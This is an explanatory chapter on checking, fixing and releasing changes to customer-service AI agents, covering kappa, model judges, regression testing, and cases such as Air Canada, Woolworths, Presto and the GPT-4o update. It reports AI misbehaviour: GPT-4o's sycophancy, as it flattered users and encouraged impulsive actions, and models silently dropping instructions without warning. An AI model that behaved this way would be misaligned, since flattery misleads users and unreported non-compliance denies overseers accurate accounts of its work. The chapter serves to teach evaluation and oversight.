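To test a scorecard, two reviewers score the same conversations independently. The simplest measure is how often they agree, but this rate can be high even when they rarely agree about which conversations are faulty.

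For example, Ana and Ben score the same 100 conversations and each mark 10 as faulty, but only 5 of those are the same. They agree on these 5 and on the 85 that both consider sound, so their agreement is 90%. But most of this agreement would happen by chance. If each had marked 10% as faulty at random, both would mark a conversation faulty 1% of the time and sound 81% of the time, for an expected agreement of 82%.

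*Cohen's kappa*, written $\kappa$, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Kappa depends heavily on how common the faults are. If Ana and Ben had each marked 50 conversations faulty, with 45 in common, their agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

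When a scorecard uses grades instead of yes or no, reviewers can use a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. In the quadratic version, a gap of two grades counts four times as much as a gap of one. *NormasTCU* (2026) used this measure in a Brazilian Portuguese task where people graded how relevant documents were to a search. Kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average of 0.80 between people on another set of 1,994 items, each scored by three people.

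Reviewers settle disagreements by comparing their reasons. If Ben missed a line of the transcript, he corrects his score. If only Ana had seen the current returns policy, Ben needs access to it too. Often the scoring question is unclear. Ana may count "your refund is on its way" as a false statement because the payment system showed only "processing", while Ben considers it fair. The team could then rewrite the question to ask whether the agent described a refund as complete before the payment went through, and both would score those conversations again. If they still disagree, a third reviewer can decide.

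The team should calculate kappa from the scores reviewers gave before discussing them. Reviewers always agree once they have settled on a single answer, so that agreement can't be used to evaluate the scorecard. The team can use the settled answers as a standard for checking a model judge.

### Setting up and checking a model judge

A model judge can apply a scorecard to every conversation. Staff give it the transcript, a scorecard question and the evidence a human reviewer would need, such as the returns policy in force that day. They ask for an answer and usually a reason. Then they run the judge on conversations that people have already scored, study the disagreements and revise its instructions. They should set aside some scored conversations for a final check, since a judge may do well on the examples staff used to improve it and badly on new ones. They also need to repeat the check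 when the judge's model or the scorecard changes.

Model judges can match people closely on narrow questions. In *When Patients Cut In*, the judge agreed with the settled human answer in 58 of 60 dialogues on the question about bright light (kappa 0.93) and in 59 of 60 on a separate question. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI replies for undesirable behaviour, had six people check whether replies broke particular rules. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), while people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

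Results are more uneven when the question requires interpretation. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Kappa between the human consensus and each of three models ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. When the three models decided by majority vote, their agreement with people varied widely by criterion, at 0.97 on "No Referral" but only 0.34 on "Embellishes". An average across the scorecard would have hidden this, so a firm should check its judge on each question and have people score the ones where agreement is weak.

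These judges are known to be lenient. In *NormasTCU*, the models gave higher grades than people did, and the most lenient models had the lowest kappa with people. The models agreed with one another much more than with people. Kappa ranged from 0.63 to 0.91 between models, while most values between a model and a person were between 0.41 and 0.60, and a few were lower. Asking the models to give reasons made little difference to their grades. If a judge of customer-service conversations is lenient in the same way, it will tend to pass faulty ones, which is more dangerous than failing good ones.

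Some common statistics do not reveal this bias. A judge that scores every answer one grade too high correlates perfectly with human scores but never gives the right grade. *Judge's Verdict* therefore measured both correlation and kappa for 54 model judges. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of them also reached a human level of agreement by kappa. Several of the best were fairly old models with freely available weights, so a firm may not need the most powerful model for this work.

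A judge may also fail when the material changes slightly. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of published work, cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts and its agreement with human experts (kappa) fell from 0.78 on ordinary cases to 0.24 on altered ones. Staff at the shop could test for a similar weakness by changing "45 days" to "30 days" in conversations the judge had passed and checking whether it still passes them.

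They can test for other biases in much the same way. Padding a reply with harmless text shows whether the judge scores longer replies higher. If the judge compares two replies, swapping their order shows whether it favours the first. A judge from another developer can help reveal whether the original judge overrates replies from its own family of models.

Using several judges may help less than a firm would hope. In the psychosis test, the majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, slightly lower than the best single judge's. Voting removes only the errors that judges make separately, and the close agreement among models in *NormasTCU* suggests that they share many errors.

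### A judge at work on a million conversations

Suppose that 0.1% of the shop's million monthly conversations contain a serious fault, and that its judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of sound conversations. Most of the judge's flags would be false alarms, even though these rates make it seem accurate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
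| Sound | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the judge's 10,890 flags, or about 8%, mark real faults. Reviewers must read about 12 flagged conversations to find one fault, compared with about 1,000 if they picked conversations at random.

There are so many false alarms because sound conversations outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1. Raising the catch rate hardly improves the share of flags that are correct. If the judge caught every fault but still wrongly flagged 1% of sound conversations, about 9% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 90% of faults but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of sound conversations, about 47% would be correct.

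The 100 missed faults are harder to find because they make up only about 1 in 9,900 of the unflagged conversations. Reviewers would have to read nearly 30,000 of those to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A small random sample of unflagged conversations is still worthwhile, since it can reveal a common type of fault that the judge always misses. Reviewers should score these conversations without seeing the judge's answer, which could sway them.

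A judge's published agreement figures may not hold in live use, as this example also shows. The shop's judge is right about 99% of conversations, but its kappa with the truth is only 0.15. With the same error rates, it would have a kappa of 0.89 on a test set in which half the conversations were faulty. Raw agreement is even less informative here, since a judge that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time. The figures in *EUDAIMONIA* imply a chance agreement of only about 54%, so rule-breaking replies must have been far more common in its test than serious faults are in the shop's traffic.

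Before relying on a judge, a firm needs to measure separately how many faults it catches and how many faultless conversations it wrongly flags. The rule of three gives a rough idea of how many faultless test conversations the second measurement needs. If the judge flags none of 60, its true rate of wrong flags could still be as high as 5%, or about 50,000 false alarms in a million conversations. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the judge would have to review 3,000 faultless conversations without flagging any.

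### What people heard on Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri

Nearly all of these methods involve someone reading or hearing what users said. Many users first learned of this from the 2019 reports about voice assistants.

South China Morning Post's *Amazon confirms it is listening to “extremely small sample” of what you tell Alexa* carries Bloomberg's April story, which drew on accounts from seven people who had worked on the programme. Amazon's reviewers worked in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania. Two workers in Bucharest said each reviewer handled up to 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift. At 1,000 clips, a reviewer who took no breaks would have about 32 seconds for each.

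In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS obtained 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a reviewer. According to OODA Loop, about 150 appeared to contain no command to the assistant, so the users probably did not know it was recording. Google confirmed in *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data* that a reviewer had leaked confidential Dutch recordings, and called this a breach of its security rules.

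The Guardian reported later that month that the sensitive recordings Siri contractors heard included medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. Apple said the recordings were anonymised, but the contractor who spoke to the newspaper said they came with data showing users' locations and contact details (MacRumors, 2019).

The firms described the samples as tiny.

| Assistant | Share that people reviewed, according to the firm |
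|---|---|
| Alexa | An "extremely small sample", with no percentage |
| Google Assistant | Around 0.2% of audio clips |
| Siri | Under 1% of daily activations in its July statement, and under 0.2% of requests in its August statement |

Reviewing a small percentage of requests can still affect most regular users. Someone who makes ten requests a day makes 3,650 a year, and at a rate of 0.2% reviewers would listen to about seven of them. The number of faults reviewers find depends on how many recordings they hear, so the percentage alone is a poor guide to it. For an assistant with a million requests, a 0.2% sample contains 2,000 recordings and has an 18% chance of including a fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests. With 100 million requests, the same percentage yields 200,000 recordings, which almost certainly include the fault.

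The firms changed their practices within months. *Apple, Google, and Amazon May Have Violated Your Privacy* (Drozdiak and Turner, 2019) reported that by early August Apple and Google had suspended human review and Amazon had let users opt out. Regulators in Hamburg were investigating Google, and those in Ireland and Britain were making inquiries. Apple then apologised and announced that it would keep no audio by default and that only its own employees would listen to recordings, and only to those from users who had opted in. It ended its grading contract with Globetech, a company in Ireland. MacRumors' *Apple Contractors Listened to 1,000+ Siri Recordings Per Shift* (2019) cites a report that more than 300 contractors may have lost their jobs.

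Google also made review depend on consent, promising in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant* that existing users' recordings would go to reviewers only if those users confirmed their audio setting again. Amazon considered excluding users by default but decided against it. Dave Limp, then its devices chief, told GeekWire that information from the first 90 days of Alexa in Hindi had helped improve its accuracy by 30–35%, and that Amazon needed recordings from many places and kinds of people.

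Limp was defending his company's interests, but he had a point about sampling. Although requiring consent protects users, the resulting sample is no longer random, and people who opt in may differ from those who do not. If speakers with a certain accent rarely volunteer, reviewers will seldom hear the assistant misunderstand them, however many other recordings they check.

Lawsuits over the recordings continued for years. Apple reached a $95 million settlement with smartphone users in December 2024. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports that Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million, subject to a judge's approval, while denying wrongdoing. Users mainly complained that the assistant had recorded them without a command and that Google had used the recordings for advertising. The case also involved human review. Bloomberg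 Law's *Google Agrees to Pay $68 Million Over Device Recordings Suit* (2026) reports that, under the proposed terms, people could claim a share if Google had passed their recordings to an outside review company.

Firms' current rules differ but still allow people to review conversations. Amazon continues to have people review what it calls an extremely small sample of Alexa interactions. Users can limit the use of their recordings, delete them or choose not to save them. Even if a user saves no recordings, Amazon keeps the text transcripts for 30 days after the last exchange in a chat unless the user deletes them sooner.

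Google's chatbot Gemini has a Keep Activity setting that controls whether Google may use a person's chats to improve its AI. Even when the setting is off, human reviewers may still read chats to help protect the company, its users and the public (Google, 2026). Users cannot withdraw a chat once a reviewer has seen it. Google separates reviewed chats from the user's account, and Notebookcheck quotes its rule that they can be kept for up to three years, even if the user deletes their own copy.

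## Correcting a fault and releasing the change

Once reviewers have found a fault, someone has to repair it without breaking anything else. In an invented example, the kettle shop extends its return window from 30 days to 45 on 1 October. Twelve days later, a reviewer reads the conversation about the 35-day-old leaking kettle and sees that the agent refused a refund because the customer had missed a "30-day deadline".

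As before, refunds make up 2% of the shop's million monthly conversations. If one refund conversation in ten concerns a purchase 31 to 45 days old, and the agent gets 30% of those wrong, it wrongly refuses about 600 customers a month, or 20 a day. About 240 people have had the wrong answer by the time the reviewer notices. Correcting the agent doesn't help them, so staff also need to search the records for refunds refused since 1 October on purchases of that age, and contact those customers.

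### Reproducing the fault

A designer or engineer first tries to make the agent repeat the mistake. They need the conversation up to the refusal, along with the documents, instructions, order data and model version the agent used that day. The technology company T-Tech, whose support agent answers questions about a bank's referral rewards, has test software that replays old conversations with an export of the customer's records from the time of the chat (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*). Without an export like this, a rerun might use an order that has since changed.

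One rerun is not enough to check a reported fault, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the agent gets the kettle question wrong in 30% of runs, a single rerun has a 70% chance of producing the right answer, and staff may then dismiss the report as a false alarm. With ten reruns, the chance that every answer is right falls to about 3%.

Some faults are hard to reproduce because several things changed at once. In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, each affecting different users at different times. One introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from staff,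 who took more than a week to confirm the cause. Anthropic now wants more of its employees to use exactly the same version as the public.

A vendor may also change its systems without telling anyone. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. The paper suggests such a change as the cause, although ordinary variation could also explain a single failure.

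### Finding the faulty part

The log of the kettle conversation shows that the search returned two passages. The returns page gives the new 45-day window, but an old article about kitchen appliances still says 30 days. The agent received both and sometimes followed the wrong one, which explains why the fault comes and goes.

To confirm this, the designer removes the old article from a test copy of the agent and reruns the question. If 30 runs all give the right answer, the rule of three puts the remaining error rate below about 10%, and 100 correct runs would put it below 3%. If the agent still said 30 days, the designer would next check the instructions, the order tool and the model.

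Swapping one part at a time can also keep a team from fixing the wrong thing. Stoianov and colleagues suspected that better search results would reduce their agent's unsupported answers. They took 207 conversations that depended on reference documents and gave the agent the correct passages directly. A model judge flagged 8.2% of the answers, compared with 8.3% before, so the team kept its simple keyword search.

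*AskALCF* (2026) describes a support system for supercomputer users in which a fixed decision tree assigns each failure to a component. AI models supply evidence at set points in the tree, and a model judge audits the result. The system also allows for cases where the evidence does not support blaming any one component, which keeps staff from changing one on a guess.

Missing or unclear customer data may be a bigger problem than missing documents. T-Tech used an AI model to check whether the documents and data available to the agent supported 8,680 factual claims that its representatives had made to customers. About 2,190 claims lacked full support. Roughly half of these involved missing or unclear customer data, a quarter missing documents, and the rest unwritten service rules, such as whether the firm could reconsider a decision. The model was deliberately oversensitive, and about a third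 of its warnings were wrong in a test on 100 examples, so people reviewed its findings before changing anything.

### When an error crosses team boundaries

The person who finds the cause of a fault often cannot repair the fault. Kuksenok and Praß (2019) described this problem in *Transparency in Maintenance of Recruitment Chatbots*, drawing on projects at two employers with more than 40,000 staff each. Their Berlin company, jobpal, built chatbots that answered job-seekers' questions. Each chatbot sorted questions into 100 to 200 categories and chose the right one about 70% of the time. Two to four recruiters at a client typically maintained the example questions and answers.

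A wrong answer could come from a software bug, poor examples, a badly designed conversation or a misunderstanding of how the system worked, and often several of these were involved. Recruiters knew the correct answer but not why the software had missed it. Developers understood the software but tended to work on the algorithm and overlook the data. A jobpal project manager connected the two groups by running analysis scripts, explaining the results to the client and passing software faults to developers.

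This worked well while the teams were designing the chatbots. Maintenance was harder because it continued indefinitely and still depended on the project manager to interpret each problem. Recruiters could review answers on a dashboard, but they approved about 60% without correction. Kuksenok and Praß saw much of this as passive agreement with the machine, and they wanted to spread the manager's work across other roles and give recruiters better tools for finding errors. Their paper is a short account of their own firm and does not measure how much the dependence on one person delayed repairs. But if only one person can connect a wrong answer to its cause, repairs could be delayed whenever that person is busy or leaves.

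T-Tech divides the work by type of gap. A content editor handles missing documents, developers extend the tools, and the person who maintains the agent revises its instructions. The editor sees similar problems grouped together, with five examples of each. If no document contains the answer, the editor asks the department responsible for the rule and writes down its answer. In one case, the missing fact was that a customer's status updates within 96 hours after the customer completes a promotion.

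### Choosing a fix

The shop could correct the refund deadline in at least five ways. The speeds below are rough and leave out testing.

| Fix | In the kettle case | Speed | Reach | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Delete the 30-day line from the appliance article | Minutes to days | Questions for which the search finds the document | Other pages may still contradict it |
| Instruction | Tell the agent that the window is 45 days | Minutes | Every conversation | May disturb unrelated behaviour, and adds a second copy of the figure to maintain |
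| Hard rule | Have software block any refusal before day 46 | Hours to days | Every reply that the rule matches | Overrides genuine exceptions, such as clearance items |
| Tool | Have software calculate eligibility from the order | About a week | Every conversation in which the agent calls the tool | One bug can misjudge every order |
| Model | Retrain or replace it | Weeks to months | Everything the agent does | Hard to predict |

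A corrected document helps only if the agent finds it. Hazoom, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Iterate Until Retrieved*, studied agents that answer support questions for business-software firms. When users corrected an agent, the system wrote a short note for its reference material. The agent found an unrevised note for only 52% of related questions from real users and cited it for 41%. The team then had software test each note against differently worded questions and rewrite it until the agent found it, which raised the figures to 77% and 68%. These firms typically had about 450,000 documents, so a shop with a few hundred pages should have less trouble. The kettle shop also doesn't need a new note, because the correct page already exists and the old article is interfering with it.

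Instructions are quick to change, but changing them also affects conversations unrelated to the fault. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small language models. In the worst case, the number of document-based answers that met the requirements fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. Larger models may be less affected, but they can also get worse. One of the three changes to Claude Code, an instruction that limited most final responses to 100 words, made the agent worse at programming.

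A hard rule is ordinary code that the model cannot override. It suits limits without exceptions, but a return window usually has some. A tool can handle those exceptions by checking the order. Gupta and colleagues recommend building a fixed sequence of look-ups into a single tool instead of asking the model to carry out the steps one by one. T-Tech took about a week to develop its tools.

Changing the model is the least suitable way to correct a single fact, and it can have odd effects elsewhere. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training for an optional "Nerdy" personality accidentally rewarded metaphors about goblins. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the metaphors also spread to responses that didn't use the personality. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found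 the cause. Staff added an instruction to suppress the metaphors when that model is used in the programming tool Codex.

The kettle shop should delete the old line now and check its other pages for the same figure. If return rules change often, it can add an eligibility tool later.

### Adding the case to the regression test

The designer stores the kettle conversation with its order data, its date and a description of a correct result. In a correct result, the agent accepts the return and, if it mentions the window, says 45 days. The test should not require exact wording. It can also check what the agent did, such as whether it looked up the order. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) notes that such checks work in any language.

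One test case is too few, because a change that made the agent approve every refund would also pass it. The designer should add purchases that are 30, 31, 45 and 46 days old, the last of which the agent should refuse. The designer should also add a clearance item with different terms and a customer who says only that she bought the kettle "last month".

Commey suggests that staff run a set of 50 to 200 test cases on every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including past failures and rerunning the set whenever the model, instructions or search method changes, or after a major update to the documents. Staff should compare results case by case. If the old version passes 95 of 100 cases and the new one passes 94, the total has barely changed, but the new version may have fixed four cases and broken five.

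Gupta and colleagues argue that Nubank's separately versioned instructions let staff change one step without retesting everything. This saves time, but limited testing can miss a fault, as Anthropic found with the length limit. Its staff tested that instruction for several weeks and saw no decline. After the complaints, they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the limit four days after release and now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's main instructions. When the tests take little time or money, it is safer to rerun them all, even after a one-line edit.

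Test sets also become less reliable with repeated use, so an agent, like a model judge, needs a final check on fresh cases. Stoianov and colleagues used 500 conversations to compare versions and kept another 500, recorded two weeks later, for a final check. The shop must also revise its stored answers whenever a policy changes, or an agent that gives the new deadline will fail the tests.

### Releasing, watching and rolling back

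Some firms test a new version on simulated customers before releasing it to real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank does this. AI models play the customers and respond to the agent, while other software generates simulated results for the agent's tool calls. Staff decide beforehand what a new version must achieve, then run it and the current version under the same conditions. The team estimates that simulation made its development and release cycle 4.8 times faster. Because the tools are simulated, this method cannot reveal a broken connection to the real payment system.

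A release to a small share of users can reveal it, but may include few relevant conversations. At 1% of the kettle shop's traffic, the new version would handle only about 20 conversations a month about purchases 31 to 45 days old, or roughly five a week. If the fix had done nothing and the agent still wrongly refused 30% of the time, there would be a 17% chance of seeing no wrong refusals in a week. At 10% of traffic, there would be about 47 such conversations a week, and at least one wrong refusal would almost certainly appear among them.

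A slow release also prolongs the fault, because the agent keeps refusing about 20 people a day while 99% of customers remain on the old version. The shop could reasonably test a well-understood correction to one document and release it to everyone the same day. It should release changes to instructions, tools or models more slowly, because their side effects are harder to foresee.

Staff should compare the old and new versions over the same days and use more than one measure. T-Tech ran its new agent against the old one for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations each. The containment rate rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, while the share of customers who contacted the firm again within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, which suggests that customers were not simply giving up. Experts found critical errors in 0.7% of the new agent's conversations that they reviewed, below the team's 5% limit.

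The shop should likewise decide in advance what would make it withdraw the change, and who may do so at night. A *rollback* restores the previous version. Staff need to restore its instructions, documents, tools and model together, since a mixture of old and new parts may be untested. A rollback cannot recover refunds already paid, and it may be impossible if the vendor has retired the old model. If no sound version is available, the shop can only send conversations to representatives or switch the agent off. The delivery firm DPD disabled its chatbot in January 2024 after a customer got it to swear and write a poem criticising the company, according to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026).

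### Air Canada: two versions of one rule

The kettle shop's fault resembles a real one at Air Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on Air Canada's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

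In February 2023 Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of its chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the partial refund but offered a $200 coupon. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

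Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the technical cause is unknown. Routinely comparing the chatbot's answers with the pages they linked to could have exposed the contradiction before Moffatt did. The airline recorded a correction for future customers but continued to refuse Moffatt, who had reported the error.

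### Woolworths: a script nobody had retested

Olive, the assistant at the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began as a website chatbot in 2018. The Robin Report's *Woolworths’ Chatbot Went Rogue* reports that Woolworths upgraded it with Google's Gemini Enterprise at the start of 2026. That February, a customer phoned to reschedule a delivery. CX Today's *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* quotes the customer's complaint that Olive asked for a date of birth, then rambled about its mother being born in the same year.

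According to The Star's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026), Woolworths said the lines about Olive's family were old birthday replies that people had written to make the assistant more personable. The company said it had removed them because of customer feedback. Many people had assumed the new AI invented the family. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems at the University of Sydney, thinks a date of birth probably triggered an old decision tree. This is an outsider's reconstruction, but it fits the company's statement.

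If Gal is right, staff only had to delete some text to fix the fault. It was harder to know that the text existed and that an ordinary identity check could trigger it. Before moving an old agent to a new model, a team can list every live script, find what triggers it, and run common tasks from start to finish. A test of rescheduling a delivery by phone might have caught this fault. Deleting the script would not have fixed the wrong prices that people found when they tested Olive further. Gal attributes those to a weak connection to current price data.

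### GPT-4o: a warning that staff overruled

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 failed at a later stage. Some of the staff who tested the new version had noticed that something was wrong, but the company released it anyway. The update made ChatGPT more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

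OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff had combined several changes that each looked useful alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' impressions.

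The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm while engineers prepared a more complete fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The trial with users had measured the wrong thing. People often like a flattering answer at first, even if it serves them badly later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first explanation, acknowledged that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The kettle shop could make a similar mistake by judging its agent only on customer satisfaction, since customers would be happy with one that approved every refund.

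A week after the failure, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the measurements look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and announce even subtle updates. The most important commitment is to let testers' judgement block a release, because testers had already noticed the problem and the release went ahead despite their doubts.

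### Why fixes pile up and conflict

A team that repairs faults every week will gradually fill its agent with old repairs, each written for a particular complaint and possibly by different people. It feels safer to add a line than to risk deleting one whose purpose nobody remembers. Software engineers call the extra work that such shortcuts create later *technical debt*. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) lists several forms found in AI agents, including mismatched versions of instructions, outdated documentation and missing tests.

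The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of instructions, because any two instructions could conflict. With $n$ instructions there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 20 instructions form 190 pairs and 100 form 4,950. A designer who adds "keep replies under 50 words" may not notice an older instruction to quote the full returns policy.

In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models between one and 20 instructions at once, mostly about format, length and wording. With one instruction, each model complied about 96% of the time. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. The models gave no warning when they dropped an instruction. Some of the randomly chosen combinations were impossible to satisfy, so models should do better with a carefully edited set. Even so, roughly a tenth of the compatible pairs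 failed much more often than expected.

Longer lists of instructions are harder still to follow. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) reanalysed a 2025 test that instructed 24 model set-ups to include particular keywords in a report. Every set-up followed at least 92% of the instructions when given 10, but less than 70% when given 500.

One remedy is to rewrite the whole list periodically. Anand and Chattaraj had an AI model group related instructions, merge overlapping ones and state which should take priority in a conflict. For lists of eight to 20 instructions, this raised compliance by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and three for Gemini, but made no reliable difference for Sonnet. If two rules are incompatible, someone still has to decide which one the business wants.

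Anthropic now removes lines one at a time and reruns the tests to see which ones still matter. However, a line that prevents a rare fault will look useless if no stored case covers that fault. Anthropic also tells its developers to apply instructions written for one model's quirks only to that model, so they do not carry over to its successor.

Reference documents also need pruning. The cloud-support system in *Help Without Being Asked* uses an AI model to compare its stored answers with what happened later in the conversation and then keep, update or delete each entry. Hazoom and colleagues record the source and time of every correction and who is responsible for it. Staff can withdraw a note without changing the original documents, but the team leaves open how to detect outdated notes.

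Some teams also control who may add material. In *AskALCF*, software can draft changes to the documents but not publish them, and a designated owner must approve each one. At the kettle shop, the owner of the returns policy could keep the 45-day figure on a single page and have every other article link to it. The next change to the return window would then need only one edit, and no forgotten appliance article would still show the old figure.

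## Taking over a conversation while it is under way

Deleting the old 30-day line helps future customers, but it comes too late for a customer the agent is refusing now. To help her, a person has to step in before the conversation ends. The shop can either openly hand her over to a representative or use hidden assistance.

### Presto's hidden order takers

Presto Automation sold a system called Presto Voice that took orders at drive-through restaurants. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the SEC, the US regulator of listed companies, describes how it worked. Speech-recognition software turned the driver's words into text, which appeared on the screen of a contract worker, usually in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order into the restaurant's system, and software then read a confirmation aloud to the driver.

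Presto began installing this version in September 2022. It needed a worker to enter every order. In June 2023 Presto began testing a version that could complete some orders alone, but workers still entered about 70% of its orders until at least December. Most restaurants kept the original version throughout that period. Presto's largest customer used different software, supplied by Hi Auto, that Presto had described to investors as its own.

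Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto told investors in five filings that its product eliminated human order taking. It also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, but this counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. If restaurant staff took over 40 of 1,000 orders placed through the original version, the non-intervention rate would be 96%, even though people abroad entered all 1,000.

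Several senior managers saw the problem, and one complained in January 2023 that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected the record only after learning that the SEC was investigating, and its corrections were confusing. In November 2023 it disclosed that more than 70% of orders needed a person. Four weeks later it explained that this figure came from the few restaurants testing the newer version, and that at most of the others every order needed a person. Even by Presto's own definition, its software's non-intervention rate averaged 85%.

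Presto accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings. The order required the company to stop breaking securities law but imposed no fine, and the SEC took Presto's poor finances into account. The case was about misleading investors, and the order does not address whether drivers should have known that someone abroad was reading what they said.

### Whether helpers hold the AI back

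In 2024 Presto removed the remote workers from a new version called Pure AI. In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, Gee Lefevre, then the interim chief executive, argued that helpers stepped in too often, which made the AI look less capable than it was and kept it from learning from unusual orders. Pure AI could continue with an order when it was less certain and ask a restaurant employee for help if it got stuck. Presto warned the restaurants testing Pure AI that it would probably do worse at first.

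Lefevre was right that if a worker takes over whenever the software hesitates, nobody finds out whether it would have got the order right. But the worker's finished order is a correct answer that engineers can use for training. A firm could record what the software would have entered, compare it with what the worker entered, and still give the driver the right meal. This comparison cannot show how the driver would have responded to the software's next question, so some live practice is still necessary. When a firm removes the workers to get that practice, drivers and restaurant staff deal with the mistakes.

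Researchers had already built assistants that depended on people and, later, learned from them. In Chorus, which Walter Lasecki and colleagues presented in 2013, several online workers proposed replies to each message and voted on them. The user saw the winning reply as if from a single assistant. In tests with 12 users and 100 workers, Chorus answered nearly 93% of queries appropriately. In a live trial in 2016, 59 people held 320 conversations with it in about a month. Its successor, Evorus, let chatbots propose replies alongside the workers and learned from the votes which replies to accept. Over five months, 80 people held 281 conversations with Evorus, and about 12% of its replies were automated. Evorus learned slowly, and its software was much weaker than what firms have now.

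Facebook tried a similar approach with M, an assistant it launched in its Messenger app in 2015. It disclosed that people supervised M, but users could not easily tell which replies a person had written. People continued to do much of the work, and Facebook closed M in January 2018 without offering the full assistant to everyone.

Lefevre told Restaurant Business that Pure AI's efficiency was "significantly higher" than that of the version with helpers, but he would not give figures. Without published figures, there is little evidence that Pure AI worked. Nasdaq suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024 and then delisted them. Presto's decline is not evidence that Pure AI failed, because in February 2024 the company had already warned of "substantial doubt" about its future.

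### How restaurants staff voice ordering in 2026

Voice ordering has spread since then. Taco Bell now uses it in more than 890 US restaurants, according to The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion*. The usual backup is an employee in the restaurant who can take over the order. In 2025 the research firm Intouch Insight sent mystery shoppers, posing as ordinary customers, to three chains. Employees stepped in on 22% of the 120 visits in which shoppers dealt with a voice AI. The rate was 3% at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's.

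The Next Web treats the low figure as a success for Hi Auto, which supplies Bojangles. But Intouch Insight also reports that the chain with the 3% rate scored 11 percentage points below the benchmark for accuracy. Employees may have stepped in rarely because they did not notice the mistakes. The sample was also small. If the shoppers divided their visits evenly among the chains, they made about 40 to Bojangles, so 3% is a single visit and the true rate could be as high as 13%.

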